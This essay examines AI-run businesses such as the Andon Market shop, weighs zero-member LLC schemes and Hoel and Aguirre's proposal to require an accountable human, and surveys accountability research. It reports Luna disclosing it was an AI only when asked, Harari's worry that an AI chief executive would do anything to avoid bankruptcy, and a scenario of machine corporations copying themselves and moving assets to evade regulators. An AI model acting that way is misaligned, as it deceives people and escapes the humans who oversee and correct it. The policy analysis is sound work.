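# Requiring an Accountable Human for Businesses Run by AI

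## Companies run by AI agents and the human the law assumes

Andon Market is a gift shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 with an AI agent named Luna as its manager. An AI agent is software that pursues goals by taking actions, such as ordering, paying and contracting, without a person approving each step. The shop is an early example of an AI-operated business, a business in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions, whoever owns it. Such businesses are still rare and mostly experimental, but Delaware and Argentina already have draft laws for AI-run companies. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether each such company should need an accountable human, meaning an identified person who must answer for the business and has the power, information and personal stake to direct it. Existing company law seldom states this requirement, because until recently nobody could run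 a company without people.

### What Luna runs and what people still do

Andon Labs, the startup behind the shop, studies how AI agents behave when they run real businesses. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease on the premises. They then gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Luna's instructions were to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna, which runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, designed the brand, chose the stock (books, candles, prints and games), set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It works through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from thirteen days after the opening, lists consignment deals and a book club among Luna's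 activities.

Luna also hired the staff. Leib (2026) reported in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that it advertised on Indeed and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews. The founders say they only watched. Some candidates had an offer within minutes. Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked.

People do the physical work and perhaps more. The attendants greet customers and restock shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). One of them told IEEE Spectrum that it almost feels as if he runs the store while an AI keeps a checklist, a remark relayed in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He sometimes ignores instructions from Luna, the AI agent, when following them would leave the sales floor empty. But Luna handles the sales, so a customer who wants a soda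 picks up a telephone and buys it from the agent. When two visitors came in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty had no authority to take any form of payment. It took them about two weeks of emails to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

Luna does not legally own Andon Market, although the shop's homepage calls it "AI-owned" and gives Luna the title of owner. The founders signed the lease, and Andon Labs employs every worker, on guaranteed pay. The difference between Luna's title and its legal position mattered in August, when Luna became, as far as the lab knows, the first AI boss to fire a human employee. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna's own staff handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but Luna had lost track of the handbook. Andon Labs told it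 to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) writes that the humans seemed to have led the agent to its decision. Human review was a real check in this case, and it existed because Andon Labs had chosen to include it.

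The commercial results are poor so far. In late April the founders reported $2,000 in sales, against $15,000 spent on stock and rent of about $7,500 a month. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, SFGate reported, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. The actual losses may be larger. Five months' rent plus the first stock orders come to more than the $40,000 decline, so Andon Labs seems to be paying some costs from other funds. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the staff are content.

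A sister café in Stockholm, run by an agent built on Google's Gemini, had similarly mixed results. The agent secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and that in its first month or so it took in $5,700 while spending more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. Agents do better with simpler businesses. Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he doubts humans could now do much better at running the lab's vending machine at Anthropic's office.

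The losses do not matter for company law, because a shop that loses money still hires, buys and makes contracts. Such businesses will also spread beyond one laboratory. In September Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to agents with access to email, phone and banking. It is a research preview with a waiting list. The company's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", but Andon Labs is more cautious in practice. In another trial, a model named Beam runs a vending business in a New York office cafeteria. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes spending caps and human approval of bank transfers, which Andon Labs enforces from outside the model.

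### What a company is, and where the law needs a person

A company is a legal person. It owns property, makes contracts, sues and is sued in its own name rather than its founders'. The two main American forms are the corporation, whose shareholders elect a board of directors, and the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, run it themselves or appoint managers under a contract called the operating agreement. Both forms carry limited liability, so the owners do not normally pay the company's debts from their own property. Roughly in exchange, the company must keep a registered agent, a person or firm at a known address who accepts legal papers for it. A candle supplier that Andon Labs failed to pay could therefore sue Andon Labs but not Luna, which is not a legal person and can own nothing.

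Much of this machinery works without anyone thinking or deciding. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows two computer programs to form a binding contract even if no individual reviewed its terms. At a few points, however, the law relies on a human being.

The law most obviously assumes a human when it requires intent. To prove fraud, a plaintiff or prosecutor generally has to show that somebody knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. A company has no mind, so American courts treat the knowledge and purposes of employees acting within their jobs as the company's own. The Supreme Court accepted this for criminal cases in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). If an AI agent misleads a customer and no employee knew of it, there is no human state of mind to attribute to the company.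 A court might still find that the company was careless in using the agent, but carelessness is not enough for many offences.

Directors and managers also owe fiduciary duties to act loyally and with care on the company's behalf. The duties are effective because a director who breaches them can lose personal savings. Delaware's corporation statute accordingly requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. Its LLC statute has no such requirement for managers and lets the operating agreement remove fiduciary duties almost entirely.

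The law also relies on people's signatures. Whoever signs a company's tax return does so under penalty of perjury, and since 2019 the Internal Revenue Service has required nearly every applicant for an employer tax number to name an individual as the "responsible party". These signatures carry weight because the signer can go to prison. A court can fine or dissolve a company but can't imprison it. A company with few assets has little to lose from a fine, and limited liability usually means its owners don't have to pay it.

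### Bayern's company without members

Could an American company exist with no human in it at all? Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that it could, in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), and in later work. The construction needs no new law and only a few steps:

1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
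2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC will do whatever a given algorithm determines.
3. The founder transfers the software to the LLC, with any money and equipment it needs.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members left.

The remaining LLC is a legal person that can hold money and enforce its contracts, and it acts on a program's output. If Andon Labs had set up such a company in April, it would have put the lease, the money and Luna's software into an LLC, bound that LLC to Luna's decisions, and then withdrawn from it.

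The second step relies on the freedom LLC law gives founders. An operating agreement can settle decisions by a vote, a coin toss or an outside expert's word, and Bayern saw no reason to treat a program's output differently. The agreement would tie the company's conduct to Luna's output, much as a loan contract ties an interest rate to a published index. Luna would not legally become a manager, a role the statutes reserve for legal persons.

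The fourth step is the weakest because, under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a 2006 model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replies that the act lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change, and the 90-day rule is not among them, so the founder can use the agreement to remove it. As a fallback, he suggests setting up two LLCs that own each other, so that each has a member but no human belongs to either.

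Critics, including Matthew Scherer in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), have rejected the idea that LLC law already offers software this route to personhood. The text of the uniform act gives them some support. It defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is unclear what binds a company that no longer has any, or who could sue to enforce the agreement. Delaware's statute is less accommodating than the uniform act because it dissolves an LLC without members unless someone joins or the last member's representative continues it. Judges may also refuse to apply a default rule, written for the death or departure of an owner, to a company designed to have no members. No American court seems to have ruled on the question.

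There are practical obstacles as well. A bank must identify a human with significant responsibility for a company before opening the company's first account. A state can dissolve an LLC that stops filing its reports or paying its fees, though an agent that can get permits for a café could presumably file those reports too.

The dispute over the fourth step may matter less than the attention it has received suggests. Even if the critics are right that every LLC needs a member, the founder could stay on as a member and promise in the operating agreement never to interfere, or could recruit someone else as the member. Ordinary LLC law does not oblige a member to follow the company's affairs, so the LLC would meet the statute's requirement and the algorithm would make the same decisions as before.

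### Outlaws or defendants

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), his term for companies with no human controller, the business law specialist Lynn LoPucki treated Bayern's construction as settled. He expected such companies to prosper first in crime, terrorism and other antisocial business, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people because the threat of prison doesn't deter an algorithm. He thought legal personhood would make matters worse by giving the software an identity under which it could trade and accumulate wealth while its customers and suppliers took it for an ordinary firm. He argued that governments would struggle to find these companies because they often do not know who controls the companies they charter, and because a company under pressure in one place can move its registration to another.

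LoPucki based this forecast on incentives, before any software could run a shop, even badly. Its weakest point is the assumption that nobody behind the business has anything to lose. Someone writes the software, pays for the computers and sets the first goal, and prosecutors can pursue that person for harm they intended. The forecast is stronger for harm that no one intended, or that comes years after the founder has left.

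Daniel Gervais and John Nay were more hopeful about the same gap in the law. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, they accepted that entities no human directs may soon enter the legal system as a sort of new species of legal subject, and they thought the law was readier for this than many people believe. They preferred putting AI agents inside a legal form to trying to ban them. An injured person would then have a company to sue, and developers could train agents to follow the law and build other agents to check that they do.

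The disagreement is largely about whether the company can pay the people it harms. Someone who sues an AI-operated LLC can recover only what its assets or insurance will cover. If the founder put in $100,000, the agent has lost it, and the company has no insurance, an injured person who wins a judgment collects nothing. Gervais and Nay's proposal therefore depends on well-funded companies and on agents that comply with the law, and the LLC form alone doesn't ensure either.

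*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower danger that requires no criminals and no AI system that misbehaves or seeks power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot function without them. A firm needs workers, so it has to offer wages and conditions that people will accept, and workers can refuse, strike, leave or report a crime. As AI systems replace people in one role after another, institutions come under less pressure to look after human interests, even though each replacement may be sensible and even profitable for everyone involved. Competition drives this process, because firms that keep people in charge for those people's sake lose business to firms that do not. Petersson made a similar prediction about business when he told Fortune's audience of executives that the danger to established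 companies would come from rivals with basically no humans in them.

The argument is conceptual, and a shop that loses money on scented candles is little evidence for it. Human customers would also keep some influence over AI-run firms as long as those firms sell to people. But companies already sell a great deal to one another, and human customers would influence an AI-run business only indirectly if its suppliers and customers were also run by AI.

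## The argument for requiring a human by law

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people reasonably well because institutions could not run without people. A legislature could try to preserve that dependence after people are no longer needed in practice, by allowing a company a charter or a bank account only if an accountable human directs it. The best support for this idea comes from half a century of sociological research, which shows that organisations tend to acquire the features the law demands. The main difficulty, which the same research shows, is that those features often have little to do with how the work gets done.

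### Why organisations grow alike

Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber warned that bureaucracy controlled people so efficiently that they would be unable to escape it. *Institutional Isomorphism*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, traces the phrase "iron cage" to this warning. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) thought that bureaucracy was already dominant and asked why it kept spreading. They argued that the pressure now came more from the state and the professions than from competition. Organisations in the same field grow alike even while each is trying to improve itself. DiMaggio and Powell called this isomorphism, meaning sameness of form, and described three pressures that produce it.

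Coercive pressure comes from the law, or from others that an organisation depends on. Every restaurant kitchen in a city has a separate sink for washing hands because the health inspector can close a kitchen that lacks one. A supermarket that buys only from certified farms puts similar pressure on farmers.

Mimetic pressure leads organizations to imitate others when they are unsure what to do. For example, the owner of a new café who is unsure what customers want copies the menu board and loyalty card of the busy café across the street. Normative pressure comes from shared training. Personnel managers who took the same courses and belong to the same association will set up much the same annual review wherever they work.

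Only coercive pressure is much help to a lawmaker dealing with AI-operated businesses. An AI agent has no professional association, and imitation could work against human direction if the most profitable firms turn out to be the ones with no people in them. Coercive isomorphism works whether or not the organisation considers the required feature useful, as when a restaurant installs a sink because the law requires one.

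One of DiMaggio and Powell's examples resembles the case of a required human. Ann Swidler studied the "free schools" of the 1970s, which tried to do without hierarchy but found they needed a "principal" because the district superintendent and other outside agencies had to have somebody to negotiate with. DiMaggio and Powell accepted that such a role might be largely ceremonial, but added that ceremonial changes can still matter in the long run, because the people who hold the new posts argue for their own functions and may gain real power.

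### Structures adopted for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained how a role can exist without doing anything. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its chart of offices, positions and procedures) from its daily work. They argued that organisations adopt structures partly because laws, courts and public opinion treat them as marks of a proper organisation, and not only to coordinate work, as most theories of the time assumed. Looking proper helps an organisation get loans and customers, and protects it when something goes wrong.

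One of their examples is a No Smoking sign, which helps a building's owner avoid a charge of negligence or an order to close, whether or not anybody enforces the ban. Another is economic forecasts. A company may commission econometric analyses that nobody reads, understands or believes, and they still reassure investors. If a plan based on them fails, the managers can cite the analyses as proof that they decided prudently.

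Meyer and Rowan called the gap between an organisation's formal structure and its actual work decoupling. It can arise without laziness or bad faith. Following an outside rule to the letter often makes the work slower or more expensive, but openly ignoring the rule damages the organisation's standing. An organisation can avoid both problems by keeping the rule in its formal structure and out of its work. This lasts only if outsiders don't look closely, and Meyer and Rowan observed that such organisations replace inspection with what they called "a logic of confidence and good faith".

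Ceremonial accountability is decoupling applied to responsibility, in which the required person is named in documents but directs nothing. An AI-operated business would have an unusually strong incentive to adopt it. Having a person read every order before an AI agent sends it slows the whole business to that person's reading speed, while having a person sign one form a year adds almost no delay or expense. Both arrangements would satisfy a statute that requires only a named person.

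The theory also suggests that rules are most at risk when compliance is hard to inspect. Meyer and Rowan contrasted car makers with schools. Customers and governments can inspect each car and reject a bad one, but they cannot judge so easily whether a school has educated a graduate, so schools depend more heavily on credentials and classifications. Human direction of a company is similarly hard to inspect. A registrar can check a passport in a minute, but would have to go through the records of many decisions to find out whether the passport's holder had made any of them. Meyer and Rowan illustrate their theory but don't measure how common decoupling is, so their article gives a reason to expect ceremonial accountability but doesn't show that every such rule leads to it.

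### Using the pressure on purpose

DiMaggio and Powell were describing a side effect of many laws, since no legislator set out to make organisations alike. A legislator who wanted a human in every company could produce the effect deliberately by choosing resources that companies can't do without and requiring their suppliers to refuse any company without an accountable human. The state would not have to visit every business, because one that ignored the rule could not open a bank account.

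Andon Market had many such points. The shop needed a lease, a company card, a way to take card payments and an employer for its staff, and Andon Labs supplied the humans for all of them. Some American gatekeepers already ask for a person, as banks do when a company opens its first account. Insurers and courts could add to the pressure without new legislation. Meyer and Rowan noted that firms without the accepted safety features pay higher premiums and face legal liability, and a court might one day consider a business careless simply for having no human supervisor.

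Workers have had influence over firms because they could withhold their work. A legally required human would have influence for a different reason: if a company's only accountable human resigned, the company would be in breach of the law. How much influence this gives the person depends on how hard they are to replace. A resignation would have little effect if the company could hire a substitute the same afternoon for a small fee.

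Organisations also put pressure on the law. Meyer and Rowan described car manufacturers trying to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car, which they saw as normal behaviour for powerful organisations. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the economic incentives to replace people with AI will also lead companies to push for laws and attitudes that favour the replacement. Opposition to a rule requiring humans would therefore be strongest when the rule mattered most, after AI-operated businesses had become rich.

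### Hoel and Aguirre's proposal

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make the fullest recent case for such a rule in *The Rights Monster*, published on December 2. They argue that neither AI systems nor companies run entirely by them should have the rights of persons. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, a donor-funded research nonprofit. Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. The institute released a podcast episode with Aguirre, *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, on the same day.

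Much of the paper concerns consciousness. Hoel and Aguirre distinguish natural personhood, which humans have because of what they are, from juristic personhood, which the law gives to companies because it is useful. They trace juristic personhood to a commentary of 1250 in which Pope Innocent IV treated monasteries as fictional persons with some rights but no souls. They argue that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack the enduring, unified self that natural personhood requires. Their argument about companies does not depend on these claims, since somebody who believed that AI agents were conscious could still want a human to answer for what a company does.

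Some proponents of a legal requirement call a company run by AI with no human in real control a machine corporation. They worry that such companies would give AI rights indirectly. Over several centuries, companies have acquired many of the rights of persons, including the right to spend money on influencing elections. Hoel (2026), summarizing the argument in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, writes that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too". This overstates the law, since the rights belong to the company and no human chief executive inherits them either, but it is a fair description of practice because whoever runs the company decides how to use its rights. At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, but such a ban would not affect an ordinary company run by AI.

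In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) describes the central legal argument, which is that the law can do no more to a company run by AI than fine or dissolve it. Such a company can therefore profit by breaking a rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected fine. A competitor with human managers also risks one of them going to prison.

Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a rule earns $1 million, the chance of being caught is 20%, and the fine is $3 million. The expected fine is $600,000, so a machine corporation gains $400,000 on average by breaking the rule. Now suppose that the owner-manager of a rival firm also faces a 5% chance of prison and would pay $10 million to avoid prison. That adds $500,000 to the expected cost, bringing it to $1.1 million, which is more than the firm would earn by breaking the rule, so the owner obeys it.

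A legislature could close this gap by doubling the fine, which would bring the expected cost to $1.2 million. But a company can't pay more than it has. If the machine corporation holds only $500,000 when the judgment arrives, its expected loss is $100,000, however large the fine. The comparison also assumes that prosecutors imprison managers. If they rarely do, human-run firms face nearly the same calculation as the machine corporation.

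Dissolution might deter a company that valued its own survival, but the historian Yuval Noah Harari worries about how far an AI would go to survive. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) quotes him as writing that bankruptcy would be the equivalent of death for an AI chief executive, which would presumably do anything to avoid it. This concern fits an AI agent tied to a single company, which might fight too hard to save it. Hoel and Aguirre point out that software can copy itself, so an agent could outlast the company it ran. If it could move to a new company, it might not care about the old one. Nobody knows which description will fit future AI agents, so a rule that relied on their fear of dissolution would be risky.

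The paper's most elaborate scenario also depends on copying. Thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. The Marshall Islands already allows decentralised autonomous organisations, which are groups that run on shared software rules instead of conventional management. When a regulator acts against one of the corporations, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack in computer security, in which one attacker controls many fake identities. In this scenario, each identity would be a registered company with the right to sue.

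People already hide assets behind chains of shell companies. Courts can respond by freezing assets, recovering property that a debtor moved to escape its creditors, and in some cases treating a group of companies as one. These remedies require lawyers and take months. The scenario assumes that AI agents could create companies faster and more cheaply than courts could deal with them, which is plausible but hasn't happened.

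Proving guilt would be hard as well. In a machine corporation, the nearest equivalent to an employee's intent would be in the agents' reasoning logs, which could run to millions or billions of documents. Many current models reason in ordinary words before acting, so a person can at least read a sample. But some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read, which researchers call neuralese, and a prosecutor might learn very little from those logs.

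Hoel and Aguirre's main remedy is to require an identifiable human in every company, someone who really controls it and is responsible for its conduct. The rule would cover companies that do business in a jurisdiction as well as those chartered there, so that it reached firms formed abroad. Most of the other measures support this one:

- A national registry would give each AI agent an identifier, like a licence plate, that ties it to a human supervisor.
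- The law would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and developers who built opaque agents would bear more of the liability for harm.
- The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, would update them so that banks turned machine corporations away.

The last measure is coercive isomorphism, in which outside pressure makes states adopt similar laws. The Task Force can't pass laws, but it publishes lists of countries that fall short of its standards, and banks elsewhere treat business from those countries with more suspicion. Governments change their laws to stay off the lists. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), Hoel separately recommends building AI systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, which doesn't directly affect who runs a company.

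The proposal would still allow businesses to use AI. Hoel writes that rights should stay with humans and with human organisations, "which can include AI". An AI agent could choose a shop's stock and set its prices, as Luna does, as long as a human really controlled the company.

Hoel and Aguirre concede that they have not solved two problems. They do not know how far one jurisdiction may go in restricting companies formed in another, and they have not found a way to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. The second problem amounts to ceremonial accountability, and it affects the core of the proposal because a paid nominee would satisfy the words "identifiable human" while leaving the machine corporation unchanged.

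Markovic notes that Hoel and Aguirre argue for one side. The institute that Aguirre leads has been publishing on the question since at least June, when *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) discussed whether an AI should be able to own property, sign contracts or sue. Others disagree, including the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They argue that giving AI systems some rights could make humans safer, because a system that can own property and enforce contracts gains from cooperating with people and would lose those gains by turning against them. On this view, the punishment gap is a reason to give AI systems something to lose. A reply is that AI systems can be copied, so a court would need to know which copy owned the property before it could take it away.

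Existing law covers part of the gap. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. This helps an injured person who has somebody to sue, but it doesn't require a company without a human to appoint one.

### Five premises

Together, the sociology and the proposal form an argument that a legal requirement would keep people actually directing AI-operated businesses. The argument needs all five of its premises, and each could hold for some firms and fail for others. If each premise held for four firms in five, independently of the others, only about one firm in three would end up with an accountable human. The argument also leaves open whether the result would be worth the lost speed and added wages, and whether the humans would direct their companies well.

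1. AI-operated businesses need things that only law-abiding institutions provide, such as company charters, bank accounts, insurance and courts that enforce contracts. The premise would be false if such businesses could grow large without them. They might hold their money in cryptocurrency, rent computing power from suppliers who ask no questions, and trade mostly with one another under contracts that software carries out automatically. A few small outlaws would not refute it. A whole sector that prospered for years without banks or courts would.

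2. Making those things conditional on a human puts a human in every firm. This requires gatekeepers who check and who refuse. It would fail if registries and banks accepted invented or stolen identities, or if one compliant company could rent out its accounts to a hundred others that had no human at all. It would also fail if the AI-operated businesses that most needed the rule persuaded legislators to exempt them.

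3. That human has real power and information. Here the test is whether the company would behave differently without the person. An inspector could compare the company's decisions before and after the person went on leave, or slip some plainly bad decisions into the queue and count how many the person stopped. If nothing changed and nothing was stopped, the premise would be false for that company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives a reason for doubt, describing the responsible person as liable for an AI agent's acts "but absent when it acts". The agent can create further agents, with no record of the authority under which each one works, and the same person then has to answer for all of them.

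4. That human has a personal reason to use the power. The person must expect to lose something, such as money, liberty or the right to run companies, if the business does harm that proper supervision would have prevented. The premise would be false if authorities hardly ever imposed the penalties, if the company or an insurer paid them, or if the fee for looking away was larger than the expected loss. Very harsh penalties could defeat it too, by driving careful people out of the role and leaving it to those with nothing to lose.

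5. Firms cannot escape by moving. A company that dislikes the rule can register in a country without one, so the rule must follow it into the markets where it sells. The premise would be false if companies with no accountable human could charter themselves abroad and go on serving the same customers, through the same banks, on much the same terms. Departures alone would not refute it, because a company that left and lost its customers would have paid for the move.

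## What makes a person accountable and not merely named

Checking whether a company's required human really directs it starts with a definition of accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, such as a court, a regulator or a board. The other party can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first may face consequences.

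Bovens was writing about public officials, who answer for what they have already done and usually had some power over it. The named person in an AI-operated business may have none, so the definition also needs to address the power to direct the business.

### Six parts that an inspector could check

Suppose an AI agent runs an online shop that sells phone chargers, and buyers begin to complain that one model overheats. The shop's owner is the human on record. She could have five of the six parts of accountability and lack the other, and the shop would go wrong in a different way depending on which one she lacked.

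The accountable person must be identifiable, meaning the authorities can find a real individual behind the name. Otherwise the safety regulator may be writing to a person who does not exist while somebody capable runs the business. ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering professionals, warns that a company's hidden owner could use AI to invent names and matching passport photographs, or to impersonate people who know nothing about the company.

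She must be required to explain herself to somebody who can ask further questions. If only this duty is missing, she pays the fine for the chargers and says nothing, so the regulator never learns whether the agent ignored the complaints or failed to receive them, and the same thing may happen with the next product. Publishing data would not be enough, since Bovens treats transparency as an aid to accountability and not a form of it. The duty also needs a defined subject, which *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), borrowing from health care, calls its domain. Someone who answers only for the shop's data protection can properly decline to discuss chargers.

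An accountable person must face a possible penalty, meaning a loss she may suffer personally, though Bovens does not require that it be imposed. Without that possibility, she can openly tell the regulator that a recall would cost too much and keep selling the product. The prospect of a penalty makes people more careful before anything goes wrong, but *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that when an AI agent makes a mistake, the response happens outside the process that chose the action. Kun (2025) notes in *Can AI be Accountable?* that people often cannot question today's AI systems, let alone sanction them.

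Authority is the power to change what the business does or to stop it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call it causal power and warn about "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. If the owner could remove the charger from sale but the agent could list it again an hour later, she would have only a pseudo-option. Losing authority may also weaken a person's understanding of the situation. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash.

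Information has to reach the accountable person while she can still use it. If complaints go to an inbox that only the agent reads, and the agent's weekly summary counts them as ordinary returns, she has no reason to press the stop button, even if it works. She does not need to know everything. Sterz and colleagues consider her knowledge sufficient if she can recognise the risk and knows an action that would reduce it.

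Competence is the ability to judge what the information means. An owner without it can read every complaint about an overheating charger and assume that all chargers get that hot. This failure is hard to see from outside because she has the right title, powers and records.

Sterz and colleagues add that the person must be able to concentrate and act freely, and must want to reduce the risk. A registrar can't check what someone wants, so the law uses the penalty as a rough substitute for that motive.

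Authority, information and competence let the owner prevent the chargers from burning someone, while identification, explanation and penalty let other people deal with her afterward. Accountability can become ceremonial because a statute can require a name and a fine much more easily than a competent person with a working stop button.

### Control without approving every decision

A human can control an autonomous system without approving each of its actions, according to *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The two Delft philosophers developed their account for autonomous weapons, when governments and campaigners were calling for "meaningful human control" without saying what it meant. They argued that having a person "in the loop" is not sufficient, since that person might only press a button when a light comes on. They proposed two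 conditions, both necessary for meaningful human control.

Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, and its response must have the right cause. Their example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error, until researchers found that it was detecting the snow behind the wolves. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow. An agent that withdrew the charger because sales had fallen would likewise have done the right thing by accident, and would have kept a dangerous charger on the market if it sold well. To test for tracking, an inspector would have to vary the facts and the owner's instructions and see whether the agent's conduct changed with them.

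The tracing condition requires at least one human who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because each group has only half of the required understanding. The charger shop would have the same gap if the developer knew that the agent handled complaints badly, while the owner accepted responsibility but believed that it handled them well.

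For company law, the account is too permissive in one respect. The human whose reasons count can be a designer or even a legislator, and the human who understands can be an engineer at the developer, so an AI-operated business might satisfy both conditions while its named person did nothing. The tracking condition does add a test of the software, which the six parts leave out. That test matters because even an informed and competent owner can only switch off an agent that doesn't respond to reasons.

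### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) observed that the nearest human often takes the blame for accidents with automated systems. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and headlines reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them.

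In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car, supervised by a safety driver, killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver, who had been glancing down, might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had a working brake, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but she had no say in the decision to disable the automatic braking.

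American aviation rules have long made the pilot in command both directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. On paper, the person who can be penalized is also the person in control, which a law on AI-operated businesses might also try to ensure. Elish objects that computers now have much of the control while the pilot keeps all of the responsibility, though she accepts that automation has made flying much safer.

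Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer rather than the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and the publicity came after months of inquiry. Elish chose a few famous accidents and studied public perceptions more than court judgments, so her article shows how misplaced blame arises but not how common it is. It still suggests that automatically fining the named person whenever an AI agent causes harm is risky. The fine might punish someone who had no control, and it would leave whoever designed or configured the agent with less reason to fix it.

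### What Singapore asks of accountable humans

Singapore has official guidance on the practical side of this problem. The government launched IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised it in May and June. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The framework is written for organisations that use AI agents, and it assumes that people still run those organisations.

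IMDA wants leaders to decide what agents may be used for, and a human to approve actions at significant checkpoints. These include high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour, and irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For the riskiest actions, the organisation can require the human to write down a reason before approving or refusing. If the system cannot reach a supervisor, it should refuse the action by default.

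Much of the advice concerns people who approve things without thinking. IMDA suggests recording how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or very quick responses may indicate rubber-stamping. The rejection rate is hard to interpret when the agent rarely makes mistakes. If one order in a thousand is wrong, a careful reviewer and one who approves everything will usually have the same rejection rate after 300 orders. Reviewers should also have expertise in the subject. IMDA gives the example of people who have an AI write software but lack the engineering knowledge to check it.

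The accounting firm PwC, one of the framework's case studies, divides responsibility for a report-drafting system among the owner of the use case, a risk team, the developers and the staff who review each draft. This is sensible, but it could open the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe unless the owner of the use case also understands the system. IMDA also lets an organisation tie an agent's identity to a department or a supervising AI agent instead of directly to a person. Because the framework is guidance, it adds no penalty for ignoring it. It is most useful on authority, information and competence, which are hard to specify in statutes.

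### Six roles

Company law and ordinary business practice already include several roles a legislature might rely on. The legal representative, who may be unfamiliar to American readers, is the registered individual who acts in a company's name in China and many other countries. The table describes each role as it usually exists, before any changes the Delaware and Argentine drafts would make.

| Role | Identifiable | Must explain | Penalty | Authority | Information | Competence |
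|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | Often not on public record | Seldom | Loss of the investment | Yes | Can demand it | Not required |
| Director | Usually | To owners and courts | For breach of duty | Yes, with the rest of the board | Can demand it | Not required |
| Legal representative | Yes | On the company's behalf | Depends on the country | Can sign for the company | Not guaranteed | Not required |
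| Registered agent for lawsuits | Yes | No | None for the company's conduct | None | Legal papers only | Not required |
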